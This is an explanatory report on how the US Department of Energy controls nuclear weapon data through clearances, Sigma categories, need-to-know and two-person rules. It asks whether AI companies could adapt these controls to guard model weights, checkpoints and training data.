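# Need-to-Know and Two-Person Rules for Nuclear Weapons Data, and Whether AI Laboratories Can Copy Them

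## What the rules protect and the terms they use

Nuclear weapons data are the classified facts about how American nuclear weapons work, how the country makes them and how its armed forces store and use them. The Department of Energy (DOE) controls most of this information, largely through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), its agency that maintains the weapons. A person who wants to see a weapon design must first pass a background investigation and must also have a job that requires that particular item. Some subjects require separate approval, and nobody may do certain parts of the work alone. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now hold files that a foreign government might badly want to copy, and the nuclear system is an obvious place to look for ways to guard them.

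### Secrets by statute

Most American secrets are secret because an authorized official decided, under an executive order, that they should be. Nuclear secrets are protected by a statute instead. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data and gave sole authority over it to the Atomic Energy Commission, the forerunner of the Department of Energy (DOE). According to DOE's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for officials who review old documents, the category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy.

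Restricted Data are classified from their inception, as Sinkula (2018) explains in *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, a guide for the staff who review the laboratory's documents. Because the term covers "all data," a physicist who works out something new about a warhead may have produced a secret before any official has looked at it. Los Alamos handles new defense-related nuclear information as Secret Restricted Data until DOE's director of classification rules on it. Ordinary secrets usually carry a date or event that ends their classification, but Restricted Data do not, and only DOE can release them.

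The conflict between protecting nuclear technology and developing it dates from the Act itself, which is now part of *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. Congress directed officials to control Restricted Data for the sake of "the common defense and security". In the same passage, it directed them to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, because research needs a "free interchange of ideas and criticism". It also required them to continuously review what they could safely release.

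Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. The 1946 Act did not distinguish between how a bomb works and how a military unit stores and handles one, so everyone involved needed the same demanding clearance. Soldiers rotated through their posts too quickly for this to be practical. In 1954 Congress let the Commission and the Department of Defense move information about the military use of weapons into a new category, which the two would control jointly. It typically includes explosive yields, deployment locations, stockpile numbers, and safety and storage arrangements. Inside the United States an ordinary military clearance is enough for this material, but sending it to another country still requires a special agreement. Congress relaxed the rule because it was keeping people from their work, but left the standard unchanged for those who saw the designs.

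The Department of Energy's order *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (August 5, 2026) uses "nuclear weapon data" to cover all Formerly Restricted Data and the Restricted Data that concern nuclear weapons. The term excludes other Restricted Data, such as classified facts about a submarine's reactor.

### The three laboratories

According to the Congressional Research Service, NNSA manages eight sites in seven states. Three are laboratories. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design what Los Alamos calls the physics package, the part of a weapon that produces the nuclear explosion. High explosives in the package set off the special nuclear material. Sandia, which has sites in both states, split off from Los Alamos after the Second World War. It develops the nonnuclear components needed to turn a physics package into a usable weapon.

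Sandia is also the program's lead systems integrator. Its staff make sure that parts from different organizations work together, though they have no design authority over the nuclear package. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's unique role in nuclear deterrence*, Laura McGill, Sandia's deputy director for nuclear deterrence, describes the job as setting clear interfaces between subsystems. An interface can let two teams cooperate without either knowing everything about the other's part, and a research organization that restricts knowledge internally depends on such arrangements.

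Contractors run all three laboratories, so DOE's orders bind them through their contracts. When DOE replaces an order, the older requirements remain in force at a site until someone formally changes its contract. The trade publication ExchangeMonitor reported in *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) that DOE revised or canceled about 58 directives in the first phase of an initiative to cut burdensome processes and give scientists, engineers and technicians more time for their main work. One of the new orders, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), replaced eight older security orders with a system in which each site writes a plan based on its own risks for a federal official to approve. DOE's order on nuclear weapon data still names an earlier information-security order as its baseline, although the new security order canceled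 that baseline on the same day.

### Clearances and weapon design information

Classified information has a level as well as a category. According to the Department of Defense in *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (2020), information is Top Secret if its release could do "exceptionally grave damage" to national security and Secret if its release could do serious damage. Confidential is the lowest level. The Department of Energy has its own two clearances, Q and L. Under its order *Personnel Security* (2022), a Q clearance covers Restricted Data at every level and the most sensitive quantities of special nuclear material. An L clearance covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level.

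Military personnel can access the same information if they have their own clearances and a "read-in", a briefing on nuclear data given before access. The table summarizes the limits in DOE's August 2026 order on nuclear weapon data. In every case, the person seeking access must also have a need to know.

| Nuclear weapon data | Q | L | Military Top Secret, with read-in and design briefing | Military Top Secret, with read-in | Military Secret, with read-in |
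|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential Restricted Data; Confidential or Secret Formerly Restricted Data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret Restricted Data without critical design information | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Top Secret data of either category without critical design information | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information, Secret or Top Secret | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

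Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information, in the last row, is a military subcategory covering Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data that reveal the theory of operation of a fission or thermonuclear weapon, or the design of its components. It excludes arming, fuzing and firing systems, and the parts that military personnel set, maintain, test or replace. Someone who services a warhead can therefore learn about the parts they handle without learning its theory of operation. Sinkula told Los Alamos staff in 2018 that documents staying inside the Department of Energy did not need the special marking for this information, but the department now requires the marking on all nuclear weapon data that contain it.

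Only US citizens aged 18 or over can hold a clearance, and officials normally grant one after reviewing a background investigation. In rare cases, DOE gives limited access to a foreigner whose unusual skills a program urgently needs, if no qualified citizen is available. That person can see only information that the government could release to their country.

DOE formally calls Q and L "access authorizations", but it also uses that term for approval to access a particular class of weapon data. For simplicity, this report calls Q and L "clearances" and uses "access authorization" only for the narrower approval.

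### Trust, need and acting alone

A clearance is the government's judgment that it can trust a person with secrets of a given kind. It does not determine which of those secrets the person should read. Under the Department of Energy's personnel order, nobody gets access solely because of office, position or clearance. Managers may not request clearances to build up a pool of cleared employees or to avoid the work of controlling who sees what.

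Eligibility for access does not establish need to know, which the Department of Energy (DOE) defines as a determination that a prospective recipient requires specific classified information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government function. Members of Congress and Supreme Court justices, for example, are eligible for all levels of classified information without a background investigation because of the offices they hold, but each request for access is still subject to need to know. DOE can waive need to know for some former presidents and senior appointees.

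The Department of Defense's definition leaves the need-to-know decision to whoever possesses the information. Colleagues can therefore settle the matter quickly between themselves, but the rule is only as strict as the colleague applying it. Compartments are stricter. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, describes a compartment as a grouping of information, outside the hierarchy of classification levels, that controls access more finely than the levels can. In practice, a compartment is closed even to cleared people until someone admits them. DOE's Sigma categories, numbered subsets of nuclear weapon data, work this way. At Los Alamos in 2018, according to Sinkula, staff needed a site coordinator's approval to enter most of the Sigma categories then in use, while clearance and need to know were enough for weapon data outside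 them.

Suppose a Livermore physicist holds a Q clearance and works on one warhead. The need-to-know rule gives her access to the files on that warhead and should keep her out of files on the others. Because she has passed the investigation and needs the material, neither her clearance nor the need-to-know rule stops her from copying the files she opens every day. Both leave open what she can do with those files by herself.

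Two-person control is the usual safeguard where the stakes are highest. Official texts also call it the two-person rule, the two-person concept or two-person integrity. The general government definition, in NIST's glossary entry *two-person control*, is continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorized people, each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures. For work on nuclear explosives, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026) requires both people to have technical knowledge of the task and to be positioned to notice and respond to a wrong act. Both must also be certified under the Human Reliability Program, DOE's continuing checks on people in the most sensitive nuclear posts. The purpose is that "no lone individual has unrestricted access" to a nuclear explosive or another crucial asset. This guards against honest mistakes as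 well as sabotage and theft. It is also expensive, because it takes up the time of two qualified people, and it is easier to picture for a warhead than for a file on a network.

### What an AI company has to protect

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers. During training, a program shows the model an enormous set of examples and gradually adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. The finished numbers are the model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can train it further to remove its refusals. The thief also gets the result of an expensive training run without paying for the training. Because copying leaves the developer's files in place, the developer may not notice the theft.

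A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that engineers save during training, often with the training state they need to resume the run after a failure. A late checkpoint can be nearly as valuable as the finished model. Some checkpoints date from before developers teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a thief who also had the training state could continue the training. Checkpoints are also hard to guard because there are many of them and researchers need to open them to do their jobs.

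Training data are the text, code, images, human ratings and recorded tasks from which a model learns. Much of the raw material is public and hardly worth stealing. The parts that a company has selected, cleaned or commissioned are more valuable, since a rival could use them to train a similar model. Some collections also contain private information about people.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI models better or cheaper to build. A competitor who learns it can reach a comparable result with less computing power, and no one can make the competitor forget it. An employee can carry an insight out of the company in memory, and some are short enough to explain in one conversation. Model weights are too large to memorize, so a thief has to move a file, which the company can at least watch for. The closest nuclear equivalent to an algorithmic insight is a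 weapon design idea, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from its inception.

The question is which nuclear controls could protect weights, checkpoints and training data without stopping the research that produces and uses them. The evidence starts with DOE's written rules on access to weapon data and on work that requires two people. Investigations of missing weapons data come next, because the rules record only what officials intended. Audits and experiments on two-person control of computers follow, and studies of secret research then provide evidence on the drawbacks of compartments. The last sources are expert studies and draft standards for AI, including the scale of security levels from the research organization RAND, and the current practice of AI companies and of Los Alamos, which also has model weights to protect.

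## The written rules on Sigma categories and need to know

DOE has sorted nuclear weapon data into numbered Sigma categories since at least 1980. By early 2011 there were at least thirteen. Since August 2026 there have been three, which cover the vulnerabilities of American weapons, the systems that prevent their unauthorized use, and improvised nuclear devices. Complete weapon designs no longer have their own category, and anyone inside the weapons complex with a Q clearance and a need to know can see them.

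### The categories from 1980 to 2026

The Department of Energy's order 5610.2, *Control of Weapon Data* (1980), set out eight Sigma categories that together covered almost all nuclear weapon data. Sigmas 1 and 2 covered the theory and complete design of thermonuclear and fission weapons. The others covered subjects such as manufacturing, testing and stockpile numbers. In 1986 the department added Sigmas 12 and 13 for nuclear directed-energy weapons, which would aim the energy of a nuclear explosion at a target.

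| Sigma | Subject, in general terms | In force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theory or complete design of thermonuclear weapons | By 1980, until 2011 |
| 2 | Theory or complete design of fission weapons | By 1980, until 2011 |
| 3 | Manufacture and military use, without the theory of the nuclear package | By 1980, until 2011 |
| 4 | Preparations for nuclear tests and their results | By 1980, until 2011 |
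| 5 | Production rates and stockpile numbers | By 1980, until 2011 |
| 9 | General studies, such as reliability | By 1980, until 2011 |
| 10 | Chemistry, metallurgy and processing of weapon materials | By 1980, until 2011 |
| 11 | Inertial fusion research that reveals weapon data | By 1980, until 2011 |
| 12 and 13 | Nuclear directed-energy weapons | 1986 to 2011 |
| 14 | Vulnerability of weapons to unauthorized use or to denial of authorized use | By 1999, still active |
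| 15 | Design and function of use control systems | By 1999, still active |
| 18 | Complete weapon designs and weapon design codes | 2011 to 2026 |
| 20 | Certain improvised nuclear device designs and ways of making them | Before 2011, still active |

In practice, the early categories separated people who had to understand how a weapon worked from people who made, tested or handled its parts. Someone who had to know the complete design of a directed-energy weapon needed access to Sigmas 1, 2 and 12. Cleared people who needed none of those categories would normally receive Sigmas 3 and 13. DOE noted that Sigmas 1 and 2 roughly matched Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information, the military subcategory that makes a similar distinction.

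In 1980, DOE tracked paper documents more closely than its weapon-data order now requires. Weapon data could go only to cleared people with "the absolute need for this information" in their official duties. Offices sent their weapon data reports through control points, which logged the origin, custodian, copying and destruction of Secret documents. The receipt for a Secret report had to name its intended recipient. If a Secret report in Sigma 1 or 2 went missing, officials had to send a written notice immediately and report any developments every quarter. Organizations also had to confirm each year that recipients outside the weapons complex still needed the reports.

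In July 2011 the Department of Energy abolished ten Sigma categories in a new order, 452.8, describing them as obsolete and giving no further reason. Most weapon data became "non-Sigma" data, which needed no special marking or computer protection beyond the usual rules for Restricted Data. By then only Top Secret weapon data was automatically accountable, meaning that staff had to number, log and inventory each item. The 2026 order has the same rule. Secret weapon data, which can include complete designs, is accountable only if another rule requires it.

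Old documents still carry the numbers of abolished Sigma categories. Under the current Department of Energy order on weapon data, 452.8A, staff can open such a document without reviewing it, provided nobody has changed its contents. Before they send it anywhere, even to another weapons site, someone must check it for Sigma 14, 15 and 20 material and update the markings. But a companion order, 452.7A, *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026), requires staff to mark historical documents properly whenever they open them, if the documents contain Sigma 14 or 15 data. Staff often cannot tell whether an old document contains such data without the review that 452.8A lets them skip.

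The list of past categories is uncertain. The 2011 order lists Sigmas 6 and 7 as "not used", but *Sigma Category Definitions* defines them as covering the physical security of weapons in transport and at nuclear facilities. That list comes from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit that collects documents on government secrecy, and draws partly on Los Alamos and DOE papers from 1999 and 2000. It also gives an "alternate definition" of Sigma 5 that repeats part of Sigma 4 from the 1980 order, probably because of a copying error.

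### The three active categories

Sigmas 14 and 15 both concern use control, DOE's term for the systems, devices and procedures that let authorized people use a nuclear weapon promptly while preventing or delaying an unauthorized detonation. Sigma 15 covers the design and function of these systems. Sigma 14 covers weaknesses in American weapons that might let someone set one off without authority or stop the proper authorities from using it. Some design information about use control is not sensitive enough for Sigma 15, so a specialist has to judge which details belong there.

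The two categories are older than the 2011 reform. The Department of Energy (DOE) manual *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (July 1999) already controlled access to them. Before the categories existed, DOE protected similar material as "sensitive use control information".

Sigma 20 covers what DOE calls "crude, simple, or innovative" designs for improvised nuclear devices, and ways of making them. An improvised device is one designed, built or modified outside an official government agency, including an American or foreign weapon that an adversary has altered. As with Sigma 15, the category covers only some information about these devices.

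For Sigma 20, the Department of Energy's order 457.1B, *Nuclear Counterterrorism* (2026), also restricts where staff work. They may do design-related work on improvised devices only at places designated by the director of the Office of Nuclear Threat Science, and a senior counterterrorism official must authorize the work. The director also reviews the program every year and decides whether disputed material belongs in Sigma 20. The order does not explain how a person gets access, and the department leaves that to implementing procedures.

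Information in any of the three surviving categories would help a small group that had obtained a weapon or was trying to build a crude one. DOE intended Sigma 18, by contrast, to keep a country or organization from copying a tested American design.

### Sigma 18 and the compilation rule

DOE created Sigma 18 in the 2011 order under the title "Control of Complete Designs". It covered information that would help an outsider make a credible weapon based on a proven American one, with little or no research and testing. It included complete designs of weapons or their main stages, and weapon design codes, which are computer programs that model how a weapon behaves. A design was complete if it was detailed enough for someone to copy or build the weapon.

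Under DOE's rule, documents can be Sigma 18 as a set even when none of them is Sigma 18 alone. Suppose a folder holds Secret drawings that each show one part of a weapon. If together they amount to a complete design, the folder is Sigma 18. A single drawing taken from it is not Sigma 18 and does not need the mark, but it must still be protected as Secret Restricted Data. Looking at a weapon component or a classified training model did not count as Sigma 18 access either, although DOE acknowledged that seeing one would be valuable to a country seeking a weapon.

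This rule put the label where the added danger was, but it was hard to apply to a computer network. A person could open the drawings one at a time over several months and end up with a complete design without ever handling an item marked Sigma 18. The 2011 order did not require staff to mark Sigma 18 files on a site's approved classified network unless they printed the files or sent them elsewhere. DOE also told contractors that they did not have to encrypt stored Sigma 18 data. The design codes were easier to identify, because a single code is dangerous by itself, but the same marking exemption applied to them.

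Sinkula sets out two broader classification principles for reviewers at Los Alamos, neither of which depends on the Sigma system. Classification by association applies when two or more facts reveal something more sensitive together than they do separately. Classification by compilation applies to a large number of often similar items whose selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value to justify a higher classification. A further rule, the "Keystone Principle", forbids dividing classified information into pieces that are all unclassified. These principles determine how sensitive a document is. Deciding who may assemble the pieces requires a different rule, and need to know is the only one that applies to every piece.

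DOE presumed that anyone with a Q clearance in the nuclear security enterprise, its name for the weapons program's laboratories, plants and offices, was authorized to access Sigma 18. They still had to have a need to know, but no coordinator had to approve them. DOE described Sigma 18 as "not a managed program" within the enterprise, and Sinkula told Los Alamos staff in 2018 that Q-cleared employees had access automatically.

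Someone from the Department of Defense or another agency had to apply to NNSA headquarters for access, normally at least 15 working days before a visit. Approval covered a specific purpose or project and lasted no more than a year. A few senior officials could grant access verbally if staff completed the paperwork afterwards.

DOE abolished Sigma 18 on August 5, 2026. The new order describes what the category contained but gives no reason for ending it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), which announced the wider effort to cut burdensome requirements, does not mention weapon designs. ExchangeMonitor reported DOE's assurance that modernization "does not mean weakening" its commitment to security, but that assurance concerns the whole program.

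The most likely explanation is that Sigma 18 did little for the people who used it most. A Los Alamos physicist needed a Q clearance and a need to know before August 2026, and still needs both. Under Sigma 18, someone also had to review new documents for Sigma 18 content and mark the ones that left the site's network. Removing that work without changing who could read the data fits the stated aims of the overhaul.

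The explanation is weaker for outsiders, because under Sigma 18 headquarters had a say over each of them. The current order keeps part of that protection. Military personnel still need a Top Secret clearance to see complete designs, because these contain Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information. Weapons sites must still confirm the clearances of recipients in other agencies through NNSA. But the order no longer requires the separate authorization, which had a one-year limit. It also no longer automatically excludes complete designs from SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level computer network, unless they also contain data from one of the active categories. DOE's manager for nuclear weapon data can issue further policies and memos, so some of these conditions may still apply through those documents.

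The change may also take time to reach the laboratories, since any contract that contains the 2011 requirements stays in force until someone amends it.

### How a person gets access

Access to Sigma 14 or 15 data depends on two decisions, usually made by different people. One is whether a person's duties as a whole require access, and the other is whether the person needs to see a particular document or take part in a particular conversation.

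Before either decision, the person needs a clearance that covers the data. For Secret Restricted Data, a DOE employee needs a Q clearance. The 2011 clearance table had separate rows for the Sigma categories, and these excluded everyone with an L clearance. The 2026 table has no such rows, so on its own it would let someone with an L clearance see Sigma 15 material that is Secret Formerly Restricted Data. A laboratory can still exclude L holders through its own policy.

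The person must then show a general need to know for the category to do the job. At each participating site, a use control site coordinator writes the local procedures, makes sure people follow them, and approves access authorizations under them. A federal program coordinator does this for DOE headquarters and for sites that have not appointed their own coordinator. The order requires approval from only one coordinator.

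The Department of Energy limits technical discussion and distribution to people who have an active authorization and a specific need to know the information at hand, so an authorization alone does not entitle anyone to a particular report.

As with need to know in general, whoever holds the information usually makes this second decision. The orders do not require that person to record a reason or seek a second opinion, which makes the rule hard to audit. If a holder approves everyone with the right authorization, the specific test adds no protection beyond the Sigma category.

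Before sending weapon data to another site, the laboratory's security staff must also confirm that the receiving facility has the right clearance and approved storage. DOE records both in a central database. Transfers of Sigma 14 or 15 hardware outside DOE need approval from the federal program coordinator or another designated authority.

The rules also cover how documents are marked and stored. The first page must show the Sigma number above the classification marking, and a distinctive cover sheet must warn that readers need Sigma authorization. Anyone who removes the Sigma material from a report must label the result as a redacted version and keep a record of the change. An authorized person must either stay with a Sigma document or lock it in an approved container or vault. Sigma papers can share a safe with other classified papers if a folder, envelope or divider separates them, but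 everyone with access to the safe must then have the Sigma authorization, even if it holds only one Sigma document.

### Rules for networks

The current weapon-data order allows weapon data only on networks whose controls limit access to people with the right clearance, any necessary Sigma authorization, and a valid need to know "for the specific information being accessed". A network that lets every Q-cleared user browse every folder would not meet this standard, even if all its users were trustworthy.

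In 2011 DOE instead named the networks that staff could use. They could send Secret non-Sigma data to the Department of Defense and other agencies over SIPRNet without a second layer of encryption, if they had assured need to know. They could send Secret Sigma 18 data over DOE's Enterprise Secure Network, but not over SIPRNet. They could not send Top Secret data over the Enterprise Secure Network.

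DOE's 2026 order keeps one firm prohibition, which bars all Sigma data from SIPRNet. For everything else, it states what a network must achieve and refers to other security policies for the technical details. Staff can also send Sigma 14 and 15 data by secure fax or secure point-to-point message if the site's security plan allows it and they have first confirmed that the recipient is authorized and has a specific need for the data.

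A computer can check a clearance or a Sigma authorization against a list, but it cannot judge whether an engineer needs a certain report this week. Somebody has to turn that judgment into a permission on a file or folder and remove the permission when the work ends. The network rule is therefore only as precise as the groups that project staff set up and maintain.

### Individuals, job titles and expiry dates

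DOE's 2011 order allowed officials to grant Sigma 14, 15 and 20 authorizations only to individuals, not to groups such as all members of "XYZ Division" or all "engineers". Officials therefore had to consider each person, and no one could gain access just by transferring to a new post.

None of the three August 2026 orders contains the explicit ban, but its substance survives for Sigma 14 and 15. The use-control order defines an access authorization for either category as a formal authorization for "a specific individual", so a coordinator could not approve a division as a unit. The coordinator could still approve every member by name on the same day, subject only to the requirement that each have a general need to know. DOE's personnel rules similarly forbid access based solely on a person's position.

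The position on Sigma 20 is less clear. The counterterrorism order has no comparable definition, so the individual rule is no longer in the main orders, though it may continue in DOE's implementing procedures.

Sigma 18 never fitted the principle of authorizing people individually. In the contractor section of its 2011 order, DOE limited authorizations in every category to individuals, but in the same order it presumed Sigma 18 access for all Q-cleared staff of the weapons complex, a group defined by employer and clearance. The most complete weapon files thus had the broadest access rule of the four categories then in force. That was a reasonable choice if designers constantly needed one another's work, but it meant that protecting the files depended almost entirely on need to know.

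Neither the weapon-data order nor the use-control order sets an expiration date for Sigma authorizations. Security officials at each site must confirm that people with access have a valid need to know, but the orders set no schedule for rechecking. Earlier orders did set a one-year maximum for outsiders, which applied to their certifications in 1980 and their Sigma 18 authorizations in 2011. Without a deadline, an authorization can easily outlast the project that justified it. The coordinators have the power to write a local rule that could prevent this.

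There is little official evidence of how much burden the procedures impose. In 2015, after a review by the White House Office of Management and Budget, the Department of Energy (DOE) certified that the rules then in force for Sigmas 14 and 15 caused no undue burden. The department's *CM, Certification for DOE O 452.7* (2015) counts significant costs, excessive reporting, redundancy and overly prescriptive rules as undue burdens. The published summary has no figures for staff time or for how long people waited for approval. It shows that officials thought the burden acceptable at a time when the rules applied to a narrow subject.

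### Local practice

DOE lets each site write its own procedures, so two laboratories can apply the same order differently. Public documents contain the most information about Sandia, less about Los Alamos and very little about Livermore.

At Sandia National Laboratories, the use control offices set the requirements for Sigma access. *SEC301*, an undated Sandia training course for staff with Q clearances, says that the person who created an item, the project lead, a manager or the employee asked to share it can decide whether a colleague has a specific need to know. On computers, staff use access groups to limit files to named people.

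Sandia also treats Sigma 14 as accountable, although the DOE orders require this only for Top Secret weapon data. Each physical item has a barcode with a unique number, and specialists track its location in a database and check it in a yearly inventory. Staff must involve one of these specialists to move an item out of storage. The course's examples of accountable matter do not include Sigma 15. Sandia says accountable items are only a small percentage of its classified holdings, which is probably why it can track each one.

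The laboratory has also had to adapt the compilation principle to email. A series of unclassified messages can become classified when someone's reply puts the facts together, so employees must review the entire thread before they reply on the classified network. Everyone who uses email on that network must train as a limited classifier and mark each outgoing message, including unclassified ones.

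According to Sinkula's 2018 handbook, the line organizations and programs that did the work at Los Alamos assigned access limits to documents. Trained reviewers then checked that the limits matched the classification. The handbook describes the rules before DOE abolished Sigma 18, and practice may have changed since.

The most important difference is in record keeping. Sandia can tell an auditor where each physical Sigma 14 item should be. For Secret items in the other categories, an auditor would have to rely on access lists for safes, computer permissions and people's memories, unless a local rule required more.

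### A request from Livermore to Sandia

Suppose an engineer at Livermore is working on the connection between a nuclear package and the rest of a warhead. She needs to know how a control feature will affect her part of the design, but Sandia's report on that feature is classified Secret and marked Sigma 15. The steps in this hypothetical case come from the 2026 orders and Sandia's course.

She already has a Q clearance. If she has not worked with use control before, she applies to Livermore's site coordinator, who decides whether her duties require Sigma 15 access and, if they do, approves an authorization in her name. This may be the slowest step, but she need not repeat it for each report while the authorization is active.

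She then explains what she needs to the person responsible for the report at Sandia, who decides whether her task requires the whole document. If two pages on the connection would be enough, Sandia could give her a redacted version. If the redaction removed all the Sigma 15 material, she could read it without the Sigma authorization, but she would still require a clearance and a need to know.

If she needs the full report, Sandia must verify her clearance, authorization and specific need before releasing it, and cannot rely on her assurance alone. Security staff check that Livermore can receive and store such material. If the report is old, a reviewer checks its contents for active Sigma material and corrects the markings.

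Sandia National Laboratories prefers to move classified information over an approved classified network, because nothing physical can be lost. The report's custodian could add the engineer to the access group for that one file. Adding her to a group for the entire project would be easier, but it would also give her access to reports that nobody had decided she needed. Sandia's main classified network can hold Secret Restricted Data, so this report could be stored there. A Top Secret report would need another system.

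If the two laboratories could not use a network, Sandia would send a paper copy through its logistics office. Staff would look up the approved address in an official directory, seal the report in two layers of packaging and get a signed receipt. Sandia's California site is across the street from Livermore, yet the course describes carrying a document over by hand as a last resort. An employee would need a briefing before doing so on what to do if something went wrong on the way.

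When the report reaches the engineer, she has to keep it under her control or lock it in a safe that only people with Sigma 15 authorization can open. She may discuss it with a colleague only after checking for herself that the colleague has the authorization and needs the same information. When the project ends, she should destroy any copy that Livermore does not have to keep. Until then she can read the report alone, because neither order requires a second person to be present when someone opens, copies or prints Sigma 15 data.

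## Where two people are required and where one is enough

The Livermore engineer can read a Secret report on a weapon's controls by herself, but a technician may not be alone with the weapon. DOE's published rules are strict for nuclear explosives and much looser for documents and files. They give little detail about the codes that unlock weapons. Robert Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written at Sandia, traces the popular image of the practice, two officers turning their keys together to launch a missile, to films.

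### Nuclear explosives

The Department of Energy's two-person concept requires a team of two to be present whenever a nuclear explosive is not behind a dual-lock system or another security system that the department's safety specialists have evaluated. A dual lock can replace the team during storage because neither keyholder can open the lock alone.

Each team member needs permission to enter the area and must know its safety and security rules, in addition to having the reliability certification, technical knowledge and clear view of the work described earlier. A guard who did not understand the procedure could watch a colleague do something dangerous without realizing it. The Air Force has had a similar requirement since at least 1993 for its "no-lone zones", which nobody may enter alone. Pedersen did not find it in a 1979 report for the Navy and concludes that simply watching a colleague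 was no longer enough.

DOE applies the two-person concept at two levels. Zone coverage requires a qualified team in the area who can see what happens. Person-to-person coverage is for the most vulnerable arrangements, such as a weapon with exposed high explosive or one connected to test equipment. Nobody may be alone within about six feet of the weapon. Both team members must watch every operation and are responsible for doing it safely. Someone reads each step aloud, the team performs it, and someone records that it is complete. If the two cannot step away from the weapon during the reading, a third person must read the steps. When work stops, the team can move back but must still be able to see anyone who approaches.

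The stricter coverage ends when a container or cover prevents a lone person from immediately reaching the vulnerable parts. Good engineering can therefore reduce the hours that two skilled people spend watching each other.

The concept also covers some tools. Equipment that connects to a weapon's electrical circuits needs person-to-person coverage whenever someone calibrates or opens it. Otherwise a saboteur could alter a tester in private and wait for an honest team to connect it. Staff must inspect the equipment for signs of tampering and verify its software before each use, and the design must prevent software from bypassing a safety feature. Similar checks apply to assemblies that only look like weapons. At sites that handle nuclear explosives, for example, a team must perform or observe the radiation check on a realistic dummy part before anyone brings it together with live high explosive.

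The order does not apply to emergencies that require DOE's accident response group, or to certain experiments in Nevada that cannot produce a nuclear chain reaction. Sites may also use other methods of person-to-person coverage if they are approved in a safety evaluation.

### Codes and keys

Many American weapons have had a permissive action link, a device that keeps the weapon locked until someone enters the right code. According to a 1973 Sandia report that Pedersen cites, crews changed these codes under a system of split knowledge, in which two men each set half the code so that neither knew all of it. On one type of five-digit combination lock, each man set two digits and both could see the middle one.

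On such a lock, each man was missing only two digits, which leaves 100 possibilities. Dividing a short code in half is therefore safe only if something prevents repeated guesses. Organizations also divide cryptographic keys, the secret numbers that decrypt files, which are much harder to guess because they are longer. Secret sharing, a mathematical technique discussed later with the experiments on computers, divides a key so that someone with one part learns nothing about the whole key.

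Split knowledge does not require two people to watch each other, because neither has enough information to act alone. But it protects the weapon only until they enter the code. It can also lock out the rightful users if one person dies or forgets their half, so someone has to keep and guard a spare copy of each half.

Codes can also protect against a threat that would defeat a two-person team. In 1962 Jerome Wiesner, who chaired President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee, listed four objectives for the locks on weapons operated by NATO members. One was to guard against "an individual psychotic", and another was to make a weapon useless to an organized group that seized it. Two guards might stop one disturbed colleague, but a large enough group could overpower them, and the weapon would still stay locked if nobody at the site knew the code.

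According to a Brookings Institution study, the Navy's submarine weapons did not have these locks as of 1987 because so many people had to take part in a launch. Crew members with no other role in the launch sequence held the keys until two teams of officers had verified the order.

Current procedures for weapon codes are mostly not public. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires contractors to evaluate weapons, including their digital controls and codes, for the risk of deliberate unauthorized use. It does not specify how many people must set a code, and refers to a separate directive for further guidance on the evaluations. The 1973 report is good evidence of how split knowledge worked then, but the procedure may have changed since.

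### Documents and files

The rules for other weapon data also let one authorized person read alone, as the Livermore engineer can with Sigma 15. The Department of Energy's order on Sigma 20 contains no two-person rule, and neither does its general order on weapon data. For Sigma 14 and 15 data on a computer, the Department requires controls "equivalent" to those for paper. Since one authorized person can read the paper alone, this does not imply that a second person must be present when someone reads the data on a screen.

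The orders do not explain why data and explosives are treated so differently, but there are practical reasons. Someone alone with an explosive for a few minutes might cause a disaster, and relatively few people need to be near one. Weapon designers read classified material throughout the working day. Giving every reader a companion would roughly double the staff time and still not stop readers from remembering a design. The companions would also need to be authorized to see the material, so the rule would expose more people to secrets they did not need for their own work.

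An individual laboratory could still have a stricter rule. The Department of Energy's new security order has no two-person rule in its sections on classified matter and physical protection. It leaves locks and keys, vaults, secure storage, and screening at entrances and exits to each site's security plan. An approved plan has the force of a DOE order, and DOE can fine a contractor that violates it. Sites do not normally publish these plans, so the public orders are good evidence that DOE has no general two-person rule for reading weapon data but weak evidence of the practice in a particular vault at Livermore.

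### Vaults, media libraries and computers

The most detailed public account of local practice is Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Annual Security Refresher* (2008), a training course for everyone who worked there. At the time, Los Alamos kept its accountable removable media in special libraries, each run by a custodian. Accountable media included any disk or tape with Secret Restricted Data on it, so the system covered many ordinary weapon files as well as those in Sigmas 14, 15 and 20.

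The table compares the Los Alamos rules with DOE's current orders and with the Sandia course described earlier.

| Act | Who must take part | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Attending an open Sigma 14 or 15 document | One authorized person with a need to know | All DOE sites, 2026 |
| Sending a Sigma 14 or 15 file | One sender, after verifying the recipient's authorization and need | All DOE sites, 2026 |
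| Moving a Sigma 14 item out of storage | The employee and an accountability specialist | Sandia, undated |
| Borrowing accountable media | A borrower on a manager's list, and the library custodian | Los Alamos, 2008 |
| Using the media after borrowing them | The borrower | Los Alamos, 2008 |
| Making a new accountable disk | One person, who then takes it to the custodian | Los Alamos, 2008 |
| Administering a classified computer system | No published rule on the number of people | All three laboratories |

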